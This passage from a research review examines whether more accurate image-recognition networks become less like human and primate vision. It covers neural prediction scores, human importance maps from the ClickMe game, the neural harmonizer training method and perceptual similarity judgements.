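| Mouse by a brick wall | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Lorry by a brick wall | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Toy car on a carpet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For Model A, 4 × A1 + 2 × A2 gives the neuron's response to every image. For Model B, 6 × B1 − 2 × B2 does the same: the horse gives 12 − 6 = 6 and the mouse gives 6 − 2 = 4. The fit gives the brick-wall unit a weight of zero. Both models score perfectly and would also do so on new images, so testing on images left out of the fitting cannot distinguish them. Model B could have a thousand more units for backgrounds and still score perfectly, given enough data to fit the weights.

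In *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) warn that using thousands of model units to predict each neuron can turn a model into a generic approximator that reveals little about biology. They therefore also compared networks using only a small set of units. Their network, a version of AlexNet that learns layer by layer, still predicted V1, V2 and V4 neurons better than the same architecture trained for object recognition. They chose AlexNet partly because newer architectures are much better at computer vision tasks but hardly better at predicting neurons.

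A stricter map would tell more models apart. The strictest would pair each model unit with a single neuron, but two monkeys' brains probably don't correspond neuron by neuron, so even a real brain might fail this test. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) bases the choice of map on comparisons between animals. The map should be flexible enough to predict one animal's responses from another's, but strict enough to distinguish different neural mechanisms.

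### Comparing a model with several brain regions at once

Höfling and colleagues kept the usual scoring methods and added a further test. They compared the 47 models with 19 regions of visual cortex, using fMRI data from ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second video clips. On the standard scores, several models tied for the top in most regions. A model counted as tied if its average score fell within the best model's 95% confidence interval, which they computed by repeatedly resampling the ten people. V-JEPA 2, which learns from video without labels, scored best overall. Versions of CLIP and a model trained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes came close.

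Under linear prediction, the best models did at least as well as another person's brain in almost every region. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* proposes that a model should differ from a brain no more than one brain differs from another, and these models would meet that standard. Höfling and colleagues conclude that the linear score has reached its limit on these data and can no longer be used to tell good models apart.

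Höfling and colleagues' new test uses the relations between regions. One person's V1 predicts another person's V1 well, but predicts regions further along the visual pathway less well. Each region therefore has its own profile of scores across all 19 regions, and these profiles were very similar from one person to the next. For some regions, they also resembled the physical wiring between brain areas. A model layer that resembles V1 should produce V1's profile too, so the test correlates each model's profile with the human one.

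No model matched human brains as closely as they matched each other, and the models with the best standard scores often did not score best on this test. V-JEPA 2 did badly in most regions. Under linear prediction, its layers predicted V1 and much higher areas about equally well, which suggests that they contain a wide mix of features from which the linear fit can select the ones that predict each region. Such a model may be useful for predicting brain responses without working the way V1 does.

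This could mean that the strongest models are moving away from the brain in a way that standard scores miss. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) also hints at this, finding that the order of AlexNet's layers matches the order of brain areas more clearly than in a ResNet or a vision transformer, both of which are usually more accurate. But three networks are too few to establish a trend, and Raugel and colleagues found the opposite within one family, DINOv3, whose layer order matched the brain's better with more training and, less cleanly, with larger size.

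### Which parts of the brain's response a model predicts

Two models with the same score may also predict different parts of the brain's response. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested this on early and intermediate visual areas (V1 to V4) in eight people who had seen the same 515 photographs several times during fMRI. A region's response to an image is a pattern over its voxels, and these patterns can vary along many dimensions. One dimension might separate images that strongly activate voxels responding to the centre of gaze from images that activate voxels responding to the edge of the visual field.

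They first split the repeated scans into halves and looked for dimensions that one half could reliably predict in the other. They found few, and the top three accounted for 88.6% of the total weight, a measure of how consistently a dimension reappears. They then predicted each person's responses from either another person's brain or a model, and measured how much of each dimension the prediction recovered. Predictions from other people's brains recovered 96% of the most reliable dimension and an average of 87% across the top ten.

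The models were trained and untrained versions of four standard architectures. In some cases, both versions of an architecture predicted brain activity about equally well but recovered different dimensions. If a score sometimes cannot distinguish a trained network from one with random weights, small differences in score between two accurate networks may be weak evidence of which is more brainlike. However, the result applies only to V1 through V4, while the dispute over a decline is mainly about IT.

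### Predicting the model from the brain

In the example above, Model B's brick-wall unit did not lower its score because the test only used the model to predict the neuron. Using the neuron to predict the model's units would expose the brick-wall unit. The neuron's responses to the four images (6, 4, 2, 0) have no correlation with the unit's (0, 9, 9, 0), so the best linear prediction of the unit from the neuron is a constant. Recording more neurons would not improve the prediction if they too responded only to combinations of "animal" and "large".

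*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026, applied this idea to macaque IT. The images were 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as a bear, a face or a chair, against natural backgrounds, plus 300 outlines, drawings and other stylised versions, according to York University's press release *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). Models that explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses often contained many units that the neurons could not predict. Between two monkeys, prediction worked equally well in both directions.

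A few hundred recorded neurons are a tiny sample of IT, so they might fail to predict a model unit simply because the matching neurons went unrecorded. The comparison between monkeys makes this explanation less likely, because one monkey's neurons are equally hard to predict from a small sample of another's, and the asymmetry did not appear there. It does not rule the explanation out, since a model layer can have many more units than researchers can record neurons.

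Muzellec and Kar ran such a test in *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026). They fitted a separate regression from the neurons to each model unit, tested it on images left out of the fitting, corrected for noise, and averaged the explained variance over all units. They called the 20% of units that the neurons predicted best "common" and the 20% predicted worst "unique". The common units in their results were also more relevant to behaviour and generalised across species.

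Models thus contain features that IT seems to lack, but it is less clear whether more accurate models contain more of them. Muzellec and Kar report that reverse predictivity depends on the number of features, the training objective and robustness to adversarial examples. Their abstract mentions no link with accuracy. In the press release, Kar warns that the gap between models and brains will widen over time unless researchers correct it, but the release gives no measurements to support this forecast.

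What the monkey is doing matters too. According to the conference abstract *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, models predicted IT better when monkeys viewed images passively than when they performed a task. The difference was larger for late responses, 170 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared, than for early ones. The abstract claims the same for prediction from neurons to model, but its statistic for that comparison (p = 0.577) shows no reliable difference. Responses recorded during the task also predicted behavioural accuracy better. Passive-viewing recordings may therefore make models look closer to IT than they are when the animal is using IT to recognise things.

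### Strong features can drown out important ones

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses no fitted weights. For every pair of images, researchers measure how different the two activity patterns are in the brain and in the model, and then correlate the two lists of differences. In the example, RSA would give Model A and Model B different scores, because Model B's brick-wall unit varies so much that the model's patterns for the mouse and the lorry are almost identical to each other and very different from its pattern for the horse.

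The drawback is that the features that vary most dominate the comparison, even if other features matter as much to what the system does. *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which small networks received 32 binary digits and learned two tasks at once. The easy task was to report the value of one digit, and the hard task was to report whether four other digits added up to an odd number. The networks learned both perfectly, but in the layer just before the output, the answer to the easy task explained over 50% of the variance and the answer to the hard task only about 5%.

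Under RSA, a network that had learned both tasks looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy one, and very different from networks that had learned only the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard task did not look much like each other. One reason is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more of the variance. Another is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, each producing a different pattern of activity.

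Regression can have the same bias. If most of the variance in IT comes from a few simple features, a model that has only those features will predict IT well. A newer model might be more or less brainlike in how it computes the subtler features, but its score would hardly change.

The bias could also lower a score unfairly, because Brain-Score keeps only the 1,000 combinations of a layer's units that vary most. If the most accurate networks devote more of their variance to features such as backgrounds, some brainlike features could be dropped even though the network still has them. This is worth testing, because Linsley and colleagues saw units in one very accurate network respond strongly to backgrounds. But the loss may well be small, since 1,000 combinations are kept.

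### A false decline in V1

Testing a network at a different image resolution from the one it was trained on can make it appear to match the brain less well after training. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared small trained networks with untrained copies, using RSA on fMRI data from three people who had viewed 720 images of objects. The networks had learned from images 32 pixels wide. With the brain-study images shrunk to that size, trained and untrained networks matched V1 about equally well, with correlations of 0.046 and 0.045. At 224 pixels, a common size for such comparisons, the trained network's correlation fell to 0.023 and the untrained one's rose to 0.053.

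Leutenegger has since revised this explanation. The effect of resolution almost vanished when he standardised the model's units, by subtracting each unit's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Before standardising, raising the resolution from 32 to 224 pixels shifted the gap between the networks by 0.031 in the untrained network's favour. Afterwards, the shift was only 0.002, and the trained network was now ahead by 0.011 at 224 pixels. A smaller effect of resolution remained in networks trained on ImageNet.

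The follow-up, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (2026), traces the false result to the brain data. Some voxels respond strongly to almost every image and others weakly, so every response pattern contains the same profile. If researchers leave this profile in, any two images that strongly excite V1 produce similar patterns, even if one shows a strawberry and the other a bus. The comparison then mostly reflects overall response strength, which in V1 depends on the contrast in the image. This favoured the untrained network. Removing the scanning session's average profile cut that network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005.

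Leutenegger checked the explanation on the same eight-person dataset that Raugel and colleagues used. With the profile left in, the untrained network scored 0.116 higher than the trained one. With the usual normalisation, it did not score higher in any of 28 versions of the analysis. When he replaced RSA with a fitted linear map, the trained network scored higher in both datasets. A simple measure of brightness and contrast in different parts of the image predicted V1 better than any of the networks, which suggests that V1 scores from fMRI may be a poor guide to how well a network recognises objects.

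These experiments show that a preprocessing step that papers often mention only in passing can reverse a ranking. They compare trained networks with untrained ones, so they do not test whether good networks become less humanlike as they become more accurate.

### What this means for the trend

The missing normalisation is the only one of these effects with direct evidence of a false decline, and that evidence is for RSA in V1. It cannot explain the fall that Linsley and colleagues reported in IT, because they used a fitted linear map. The cut to 1,000 combinations is a more plausible cause of a false decline there, and repeating the analysis with the full layers would settle the question. The choice of brain area can also mislead. If larger models keep improving only in the prefrontal cortex, a study of V1 or IT will find that progress has stopped, though it should not find a fall.

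Most of these effects could hide a real decline. A linear map does not penalize a model for features that the brain lacks, and a larger model has more units for the map to use. Once scores reach the level of agreement between two people, they cannot show which model is closer to the brain. If all models share the same few strong features with the brain, changes in the weaker ones will barely affect the score. An average over the whole cortex, such as the one Raugel and colleagues report, could rise even while the score in one area fell. The fall in IT appeared even though most of these effects push scores up or level them out, which is some evidence that it is real. However, it still rests on the best few networks at each level of accuracy, and a better scoring method would not change that.

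Cross-region and reverse tests could reveal a hidden decline, but so far they show only that models differ from brains. To find out whether the difference grows with accuracy, researchers would have to run these tests on a long series of networks, as they have done with Brain-Score. Höfling and colleagues tested 47 models, but these differ in so many ways that the effect of accuracy would be hard to isolate.

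The choice of noise ceiling does not change the direction of the trend, because within one brain region it scales every model's score by roughly the same factor. The resolution of the test images also seems to matter little once researchers normalise the data properly. Passive viewing probably doesn't change the direction either if it raises the scores of weak and strong models alike, but the comparison of passive and active viewing does not show whether it does.

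## Do more accurate models rely on different parts of an image than people do?

A network can predict IT neurons well and still recognise a mouse by the brick wall behind it, because the fitted map gives no weight to units that respond to the wall. To find out whether networks use such cues, researchers compare the parts of a photograph that people use to recognise an object with the parts a network uses. Most of this evidence comes from Thomas Serre's laboratory at Brown University, which collected the human data, compared them with many networks and devised a training method that makes the parts networks use more like those people use.

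### Asking people which parts matter

Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017), in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, introduced Clicktionary, an online game for two players. One player, the teacher, sees a photograph, while the other, the student, sees a blank square. As the teacher drags the mouse over the photograph, small patches of it (18 pixels wide) appear on the student's screen, and the student types guesses until one is right. Teams score better if they need fewer patches, which encourages teachers to start with the most informative part. Once the teacher starts, patches keep appearing wherever the cursor is, each close to the one before, so the teacher can't scatter them over the whole image. The importance of a pixel is the average number of patches that covered it across all pairs of players.

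Players largely agreed with each other. When the team split them into two random groups, the groups' maps had an average correlation of 0.88 for one set of 100 photographs and 0.79 for another.

Pairing up players limited the game to a few hundred images. *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) therefore replaced the student with a network and called the new game ClickMe. The player sees the object's name above the photograph and paints over the parts that best identify it, while the network tries to recognise the object from those parts alone. A round ends when the network succeeds or after seven seconds, and time ran out in 47% of rounds. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet photographs, or about 2.4 maps per photograph. For animals, players nearly always painted the face, even on snakes. For vehicles, they favoured the front and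 parts such as wheels, engines and cockpits.

The ClickMe maps correlated strongly with Clicktionary maps of the same images, which came from pairs of human players. This suggests that ClickMe players didn't just learn to paint whatever suited their network partner. In a timed test, 120 people decided whether partly hidden images contained an animal. Those who saw the parts that ClickMe ranked highest performed at their best with only 6% of the image's pixels visible. Those who saw the parts that attract attention when people view a scene without a task needed the whole image to do as well as they could. The ClickMe parts are therefore enough for recognition, though people may also use other parts when they can see everything.

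### Computing a map for a network

A network can't play ClickMe, so researchers calculate its map from a gradient. For each pixel, the gradient gives how fast the network's score for a category changes as the pixel's value changes slightly. The map is the list of these rates, written ∇ₓf(x), where f(x) is the score for image x. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) chose this method in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* because it works for any ordinary network and has no settings to adjust.

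To compare the two maps of a photograph, they ranked its pixels by importance in each map and correlated the ranks. They then divided the average correlation by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two random halves of the human players. A network with an average correlation of 0.25 therefore scores 38%.

As with the IT recordings, this ceiling is too low. Correcting 0.66 for the small size of each half gives about 0.80. The corrected ceiling is the square root of that, about 0.89, and the same network would score 28% against it. The trend across networks stays the same.

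### The 2022 comparison of 84 networks

Fel and colleagues scored 84 networks on their agreement with people, including convolutional networks, vision transformers, self-supervised networks and networks trained to be robust. DenseNet121, a convolutional network, agreed best, at 38%. Agreement fell among networks more accurate than DenseNet121. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8% on ImageNet, scored 22%. BagNet33 scored about the same, with an ImageNet accuracy of 63%, and it classifies an image by adding up evidence from small patches, ignoring how they are arranged. The trade-off was similar on the photographs from Clicktionary.

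This evidence has the same weakness as the early evidence on IT, because Fel and colleagues also summarise it with a Pareto front. ConvNeXt's low score is more informative, but it comes from a single network.

Fel and colleagues also averaged the human maps into one blob near the centre of the frame and compared it with the human map of each photograph. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched the human maps better than this blob did. Objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be near the middle, so a map that ignores the image can still overlap with what people painted. A low score can therefore mean that a network uses the background, or only that its map spreads over the whole frame while people's maps are concentrated in the middle.

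Eye-tracking comparisons can also overstate how closely models match people, because people tend to look at the centre of an image. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, after allowing for this tendency, its models still captured something about where people look in each particular image, but less than the raw scores suggested.

### A test that needs no gradient

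Fel and colleagues also had people and networks judge whether images showed an animal. The researchers used 200 greyscale photographs from Clicktionary, half of animals and half of vehicles, and covered most of each one with noise. The visible region started at the pixel that people had ranked as most important and grew outwards to include between 1% and 100% of the important pixels. The 199 participants saw each image for 400 milliseconds and had another 150 milliseconds to answer, though the paper's appendix gives a total of 650 milliseconds rather than 550. A network's answer counted as "animal" if its top-ranked category was an animal.

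Fel and colleagues plotted each observer's accuracy, relative to its accuracy on the uncovered images, against the share of important pixels visible. They compared the networks' curves with the average human curve. Among ordinary networks, BagNet33 came closest to the human curve, and networks with higher ImageNet accuracy again tended to be less like people. An ordinary vision transformer needed more of the object to be visible than people did to answer equally well.

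This is better evidence of a real difference than the maps, because it compares decisions and does not depend on the method used to calculate a network's map. But it covers only ten categories, and greyscale objects surrounded by noise are unlike the photographs that most networks train on. A network might do badly because the noise disrupts it rather than because it normally relies on different features than people do.

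The two kinds of test also rank networks differently. BagNet33 was the most humanlike network in the timed test but scored only 22% on the ClickMe maps. Across the ordinary networks, agreement with people in the timed test correlated at 0.51 with agreement on ClickMe maps. Its correlation with agreement on Clicktionary maps was only 0.21 and not statistically significant, even though the timed test used Clicktionary's images and maps.

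### The 2025 comparison

Linsley, Feng and Serre repeated the map comparison on several hundred networks from the TIMM library and plotted agreement against accuracy on the corrected ImageNet labels. Agreement rose with accuracy up to an adversarially trained version of ResNet-50, whose agreement score was about 50%, and then dropped steeply. The paper describes this score as about half of the variance in the human maps. If the score is a correlation scaled as in 2022, the share of variance would be its square, about a quarter.

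They also looked for differences between networks that might account for the scores. Training data and training method were both associated with agreement among networks less accurate than the ResNet-50, but neither was among the more accurate networks. As with IT prediction, no single aspect of modern training explains the drop.

Adversarial training probably contributed to the best network's result. It teaches a network not to react strongly to small changes in pixels, and a gradient map measures how strongly the network reacts to them. Adversarial training may therefore make the map look more human without much changing which parts of the object the network uses. It also tends to reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary images, which would help explain why the peak is at a middling accuracy.

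Fel's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, reports that networks tend to have maps that agree better with human reasoning when their output can never change by more than their input does.

### What gradient maps can and cannot show

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to an image, which can differ from what a network's answer depends on. Suppose a network gives "cat" its highest possible score whenever either the ears or the muzzle is clearly visible. In a photograph that shows both, slightly dimming either one doesn't change the score, because the other is enough. The gradient is zero for both, even though the network uses nothing else. If more accurate networks reach their highest score in this way more often, their gradient maps could get worse for that reason alone.

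Human maps may not show which parts of an image a player's own visual system used, because players paint the parts that would best help a partner. People also paint in blobs, while a model's gradient can vary sharply from one pixel to the next. Fel and colleagues tested whether this fine detail explained the trade-off by shrinking the maps 4-fold and 16-fold, which averages the detail away. The trade-off persisted at both sizes.

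The method used to measure which parts of an image a network relies on can matter more than the choice of network. Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues applied three methods to VGG16 and correlated the results with the Clicktionary maps. A method that traces the final score backwards through the layers to the pixels gave 0.33, and one that locates the evidence for each category in the last layers gave 0.10 or less. A sensitivity analysis, the type of method that includes gradient maps, gave 0.03. The gap of 0.30 between the first and last methods is larger than the raw correlations for DenseNet121 (about 0.25) and ConvNeXt (about 0.15) in 2022.

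Vision transformers allow another kind of map, since each of their layers calculates explicit weights for how much each patch draws on every other patch. Combining the weights over all layers gives a map called an attention rollout. For an ordinary vision transformer, Fel and colleagues found that this map correlated with the ClickMe maps at 0.393, while its gradient map scored 28.7%. The rollout's score is slightly above that of DenseNet121, the best of the 84 networks by gradient, if 0.393 is already relative to the human ceiling, and well above it if 0.393 is a raw correlation. So the transformer ranks as poorly aligned by its gradient map but very well aligned by its rollout. The rollout is no more reliable, as a network can give a patch a large weight and then make little use of it, but the result suggests that gradient maps are not a safe way to compare convolutional networks with transformers.

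The problem is clearer with unusual architectures. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) applies Fel and colleagues' procedure to a classifier that takes images compressed by a separate, pretrained network. A gradient calculated through the compression network might mainly reflect that network's properties, so the paper calculates importance another way.

Even a reliable map shows only which pixels matter to a network, not what the network uses them for. The maps for two networks might both highlight a cat's face, even though one network relies on the face's shape and the other on the texture of its fur. When Fel tested such maps with people trying to understand a network, the maps helped expose biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones.

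Gradient maps are therefore weak evidence for ranking different architectures. They are better for comparing two versions of one network that differ only in training, because most of the distortions then affect both versions.

### Why accurate networks might rely on other features

Fel and colleagues observed that people's maps contained less context and more of the object's parts than networks' maps. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) investigated this by breaking down the activity of two ResNet-50 networks, both fitted to IT neurons, into recurring image features and ranking their importance. In the ordinarily trained network, the most important features for predicting the neurons were backgrounds, oriented edges and a mixture of body parts. In the network trained to match human maps, they were faces, heads and arms. Ordinary training can therefore make background important, but comparing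 two networks of the same design cannot show that reliance on background grows with accuracy.

Linsley, Feng and Serre report, with example maps, that vision transformers often rely on watermarks as well as backgrounds. A watermark can predict the category if, for instance, many photographs of a product come from a seller who stamps them. Networks that train on more images and fit them more closely have more chances to pick up such cues. But they chose the maps to illustrate the point, so the maps don't show how common this reliance is, and nobody in these studies removed the watermarks to measure how much accuracy dropped.

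When a photograph shows several objects but has one label, a network can gain accuracy by learning which object the labellers tended to choose in that kind of scene, which may require attending to the scene rather than the object. Fel and colleagues thought that recent gains in accuracy probably come at least partly from such shortcuts. Linsley, Feng and Serre tested networks on corrected labels so that this shortcut would not be rewarded, and agreement with people still fell. But the networks had trained on the original labels, so they could still have learned the labellers' habits.

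Some differences might arise because networks use real cues that people overlook. If only networks that beat people overall could do this, it could not explain the whole fall, since only four networks in the 2025 comparison beat people overall. But a network could become better than people at telling dog breeds apart long before it beats them on average.

The human maps may make this difference look larger than it is. In Clicktionary, the expected answer for a photograph of a border collie was "dog", so the map shows what separates a dog from a truck or a shark. A network trained on ImageNet has to separate border collies from other dogs, and the coat may be more useful for that than the face. ClickMe players saw the specific category name, but many probably did not know how similar breeds differ. If much of the progress on ImageNet comes from better distinguishing similar categories, networks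 could agree less with these maps without getting worse at the task people were doing.

**Fine detail.** Images contain coarse patterns, such as the overall light and dark areas, and fine ones, such as the texture of fur. Spatial frequency measures how fine a pattern is, in cycles (pairs of light and dark stripes) across the image. People seem to need a middle band of roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image to recognise objects, and noise in this band disrupts recognition far more than noise elsewhere. Ordinary convolutional networks use a broader range of frequencies.

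Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested whether this difference makes networks unlike people. They used seven networks, each trained to match fMRI activity from a different area of the human ventral stream. To find which frequencies a network relied on, they calculated the smallest image changes that would fool it and measured how fine those changes were. Networks trained on later brain areas were harder to fool, and they relied more on the human band and very coarse patterns and less on the finest detail. Across the networks, the shift towards the human band correlated with robustness at 0.98.

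They then tried to produce the same benefits by changing the frequencies alone. They trained new networks on photographs, 30% or 50% of which kept their structure in only one frequency band, with the other frequencies scrambled. The networks came to rely on the chosen band. But those pushed towards the human band became easier to fool than ordinary networks, and those pushed towards coarse patterns became only slightly harder to fool. Pushing towards both at once also made things worse. None of the new networks matched V1, V4 or a later visual area nearly as well as the guided networks did.

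A shift in frequency therefore seems to accompany more brainlike representations without causing them. This makes fine detail less likely to be the main cause of the gap between networks and people. However, the experiment compared networks by robustness and brain similarity, and did not test whether more accurate networks rely on finer detail.

### How the neural harmonizer works

Fel and colleagues' neural harmonizer trains a network to classify images and to have a humanlike map at the same time. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues had already tried a simpler version in 2018, when they used ClickMe maps to train a component that decides which parts of an image a network should emphasise. Accuracy rose and the network's features became more like people's. The harmonizer needs no special component, so it works with any network for which one can calculate a gradient. For each training image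 with a ClickMe map, it does the following:

1. The network classifies the image, and the usual classification error measures how wrong it was.
2. The harmonizer calculates the network's gradient map for the image.
3. It blurs and shrinks both maps repeatedly to give a series of coarser versions. People paint imprecisely, so the coarse versions matter more than an exact match at every pixel.
4. In each version, it subtracts the map's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then replaces negative values with zero. This leaves only the areas that are more important than average and removes differences in scale.
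5. It measures the distance between the human and the network version at each size and adds up the distances.
6. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the classification error and this total distance together.

In symbols, the network learns to minimise

L = λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖ + classification error + λ₂ Σ θ²

Here g is the network's map, φ is the human map and Pᵢ is the version at size i. The function z subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, and the plus sign keeps only positive values. The last term discourages large weights (θ), which is standard practice. The number λ₁ sets how much the human maps count. For images without a human map, the first term drops out.

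Take a single size and a photograph of a cat on a sofa, divided into four regions:

| Region | Human map | Human map after step 4 | Network map | Network map after step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 6 | 1.41 | 10 | 0 |
| Muzzle | 4 | 0.47 | 10 | 0 |
| Sofa | 1 | 0 | 40 | 1.63 |
| Wall | 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The distance between the two processed maps is √(1.41² + 0.47² + 1.63²), or about 2.2. To reduce this distance, the network has to become more sensitive to the ears and muzzle and less sensitive to the sofa. If its map were 60, 40, 10 and 10, the distance would be zero, because the map would have the same pattern as the human one, with every number ten times larger.

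### What harmonizing changed

The clearest comparison is for a vision transformer, whose agreement with ClickMe maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6% when Fel and colleagues trained it with the harmonizer. Its ImageNet accuracy also rose by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50 improved on both measures too, while EfficientNetB0 gained a lot of agreement and very little accuracy. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues later trained six harmonized networks:

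| Harmonized network | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with human maps |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 69.3% | 61.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 72.6% |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 75.9% | 73.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.2% | 45.0% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.5% | 52.3% |
| MaxViT-tiny | 78.6% | 45.3% |

Higher agreement with ClickMe maps is partly expected, since the harmonizer trains networks to match them. Tests that were not part of the training provide stronger evidence. Harmonized networks also agreed better with people in the timed animal test, and the harmonized vision transformer departed most clearly from the trade-off. Linsley, Feng and Serre report that harmonized networks are also more humanlike in which adversarial changes fool them.

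Harmonizing hardly changed the attention rollouts, which scored 0.38 for the harmonized transformer and 0.393 for the ordinary one. Fel and colleagues conclude that harmonizing affects how the network combines information into a decision rather than where it directs attention. The network's decisions also became more like people's in the timed test, which a tidier gradient alone would not explain.

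The harmonized networks also led in predicting IT, even though the maps came from people playing a game and contained no brain data. They led in all three sets of recordings and explained 50% to 60% of the variance. But ClickMe players nearly always paint an animal's face, and these recordings came from face patches. A network that has learned to emphasise faces should predict such neurons better, even if it is no closer to the rest of IT. Testing the harmonized networks on the standard Brain-Score recordings would show whether the improvement is general.

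The same transformer scored 28.7% or 72.6% depending on its training, so architecture does not force networks to use different parts of an image than people do. The results also show that a network can become more humanlike in this respect without losing accuracy. Ordinary ImageNet training evidently does not produce this change by itself, perhaps because many sets of features give the same accuracy and the labels provide no reason to prefer the ones people use.

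It is less certain that the same holds at the accuracies where the decline appears. The most accurate harmonized network reached 78.6%, about seven points below the ConvNeXt in the 2022 comparison, and the vision transformer's gain started from a fairly low accuracy. Fel and colleagues did not harmonize very large models such as CLIP because of their training cost, and they suspect doing so might need more human maps than ClickMe provides. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues propose extending the maps from about 200,000 images to all 1.2 million ImageNet training images.

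### Evidence from other groups

Researchers outside the Brown laboratory have mostly used human maps or gaze to train or test particular models, without measuring how agreement changes across many increasingly accurate ones. For example, *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* uses the ClickMe benchmark, but its models differ in how far their training combines classifying images with generating them.

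*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) supports the claim that a model's attention can become more humanlike without a loss of accuracy. Knights adjusted the attention weights of a pretrained vision transformer, Google's ViT-B/16, to match maps of where people's eyes rest on an image. Agreement with the human maps improved on five measures, and the network developed a stronger preference for animate things, which people also have. Its accuracy did not change on ImageNet, on corrupted versions of ImageNet images, or on photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. Knights also trained a control network on shuffled maps, which helped separate the effect of the human data from the effect of extra training.

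The same procedure made a ResNet-50 both less accurate and less humanlike. Knights suggests that transformers are uniquely suited to this kind of change because their attention is separate from the rest of their processing, but the harmonizer's success with a ResNet-50 is evidence against that as a general rule. The two procedures also differ in that Knights adjusted a finished network using eye movements, while the harmonizer trained networks on labels together with maps of the parts people painted.

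*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* found that two recent image-text models of similar size differed considerably in how well their attention matched human gaze. Molmo, with 7 billion parameters, matched it about as well as the best model trained for the study, while Qwen3.5, with 9 billion, matched it much less well. The difference could come from the training data, the architecture or the way each model's attention weights are converted into a map, and two models are too few to tell which.

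## Do more accurate models judge similarity less like people?

A network could rely on the same parts of a photograph as people do and still judge differently which photographs are alike. Researchers test this in two ways. In one, people choose which of two damaged copies of a picture looks closer to the original, and more accurate networks match their choices slightly less well. In the other, people choose which photographs of different objects belong together, which draws on what they know about the objects. Here accuracy makes almost no difference to the match, and a network's training matters much more.

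### Distorted copies of the same image

*Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) compared 722 networks with human judgements from BAPPS, another team's 2018 dataset. Each BAPPS item has a patch of a photograph, 64 pixels wide, and two distorted versions of it. The distortions include noise, blur, compression and the errors that software makes when it sharpens or colours a picture. For each test item, five people chose the version that looked closer to the original.

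The researchers feed a network all three patches and record its activity in several layers. At each position in a layer, they rescale the activity to a standard size and take the squared difference between the original and each distorted version. They average these differences over positions and add the averages across layers to get one distance for each version. The version with the smaller distance counts as the network's choice.

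The network's score on an item is the share of people who made the same choice. If four of the five people thought a blurred version was closer to the original than a noisy one, a network that picks the blurred version gets 0.8 and one that picks the noisy version gets 0.2. The final score is the average over all items, multiplied by 100.

These scores have a narrow range. Guessing gives 50, and since people disagree, nothing can score 100. In a simulation, Kumar and colleagues found that a judge who nearly always sided with the majority would score about 80. They put the human score at 73.9, which is lower because any one person is sometimes in the minority.

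| Judge | Score |
|---|---|
| FSIMc, the best hand-designed formula | 63.8 |
| Untrained network | 64.3 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 67.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 68.5 |
| AlexNet | 68.9 |
| ResNet-6 | 69.1 |
| AlexNet trained on the human judgements themselves | 70.2 |
| People | 73.9 |

Kumar and colleagues trained their networks on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 pixels, so the accuracies are lower than usual. Among networks with standard settings, the more accurate ones scored lower. ResNet-18 classified 52.0% of photographs correctly and scored 68.5, while EfficientNet-B5 classified 66.3% correctly and scored 67.2. The team then made ResNets shallower to see how far the score would rise. It peaked at ResNet-6, which has six layers, and dropped for shallower networks. Plotted against accuracy, the scores form an inverted U. At accuracies above the peak, accuracy and score had a correlation of −0.84.

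They found the same inverted U when they varied the width, depth, length of training or penalty on large weights in five architectures. For example, a fully trained ResNet-200 scored 67.6, but it scored 69.5 when they stopped its training early. Only two of the settings they varied, both common ways to prevent overfitting, did not produce this pattern.

This is better evidence of a fall than the Pareto fronts for IT prediction, because a single network becomes less humanlike as its training continues, so the result does not depend on picking the best network at each level of accuracy. But the fall is small. ResNet-6 and EfficientNet-B5 differ by 1.9 points, about 40% of the gap between ResNet-6 and an untrained network. The fall also starts early, since the best scores came from networks with accuracies between 20% and 40%, far below human accuracy.

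Kumar and colleagues looked for the cause of the inverted U but did not find it. Comparing whole patches instead of individual positions, or using only each network's best layer, raised the scores but did not remove the pattern. Training on fewer ImageNet classes narrowed the gap between ResNet-200 and ResNet-6 but did not close it, so learning fine distinctions between classes is at most part of the reason. Growing reliance on fine detail is not the cause either, because ResNet-6 relies on it more than ResNet-200 does.

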